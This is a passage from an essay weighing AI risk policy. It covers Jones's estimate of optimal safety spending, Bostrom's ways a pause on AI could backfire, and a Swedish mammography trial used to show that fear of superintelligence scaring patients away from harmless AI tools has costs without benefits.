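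Society can also spend money on making AI safer without delaying it. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development continues and asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19.

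Despite the average result, a third of the simulations support the sceptics. In these, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With Jones's middle values for everything else, a risk of 0.1 per cent is too small to justify any spending. A sceptic can therefore oppose spending without claiming, as Huang does, that the danger is zero.

### When waiting adds danger

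The break-even calculation requires the net change in risk, because a delay can increase some dangers while reducing others. If extra research lowered the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, but the delay also moved development to a less careful country and so raised the chance by 0.6 points, the delay would be a mistake even if AI had no benefits.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. A pause for civilian companies might leave military projects running. Chips and methods might keep improving while nobody was allowed to train large models, leading to a sudden jump in progress afterwards. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another one when it was needed. He gives no probabilities for these, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't prove that every pause would backfire.

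The risks of a pause also depend on who imposes it. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead for extra safety work, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom considers this relatively safe, though he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government moratorium can last much longer, and an international one could become permanent because development could not continue elsewhere. He thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence" than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

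People who want a temporary pause on AI have their own reason to avoid stigmatising it. If they win support through stigma, they may be unable to end the pause once the technical problem is solved.

Bostrom also describes regulation that adds paperwork and slows useful applications while doing nothing about the real dangers. Such regulation fails the break-even test no matter how high the risk from AI is, and so does a fear of AI that puts people off harmless tools.

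### Three missed cancers

Software that helps doctors read mammograms is a good example because a large randomised trial has tested its benefits. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for nearly 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and decided whether each scan needed one reader or two.

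Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women were correctly given the all-clear, and radiologists spent less time on the AI group. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 per thousand in the other, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose that warnings about superintelligence frightened some women into declining AI support. Take 1,000 women who have a detectable cancer, and suppose that 5 per cent of them, or 50, refuse. The expected number of extra missed cancers is:

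50 × (0.805 − 0.738) ≈ 3

The 5 per cent is invented, and the true figure could be zero, because surveys of people who avoid AI haven't established that fear of extinction makes any patient refuse a scan. Given the trial's margin of error, the same calculation could give anything from less than one missed cancer to about six. Roughly seven women in every thousand in the trial had a cancer that screening either found or missed, so 1,000 women with such cancers represent about 140,000 women screened. A missed cancer isn't necessarily fatal, because doctors may find it at the next screening or when symptoms appear, and the trial hasn't shown how many lives AI support saves.

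Even so, the example shows why spillover is easier to judge than a delay to frontier models. The refusals do not reduce the risk of extinction, so any deaths they cause have no offsetting benefit, whether that risk is zero, 5 per cent or 50.

People who issue warnings could answer that they can't be heard without some spillover. If a warning did reduce the risk of extinction, even a large spillover might be justified. For example, a risk reduction of about 0.0001 percentage points would offset ten thousand deaths a year. This argument works only if the spillover is unavoidable. Campaigners can usually say in a sentence that they aren't worried about software for reading scans, and doing so has very little downside for them.

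Slowing dangerous systems and scaring people away from harmless ones should be judged separately. The case for slowing dangerous systems depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, and informed people's estimates of that differ by a factor of hundreds. Huang and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent have no reason to disagree about scaring people away from harmless systems.
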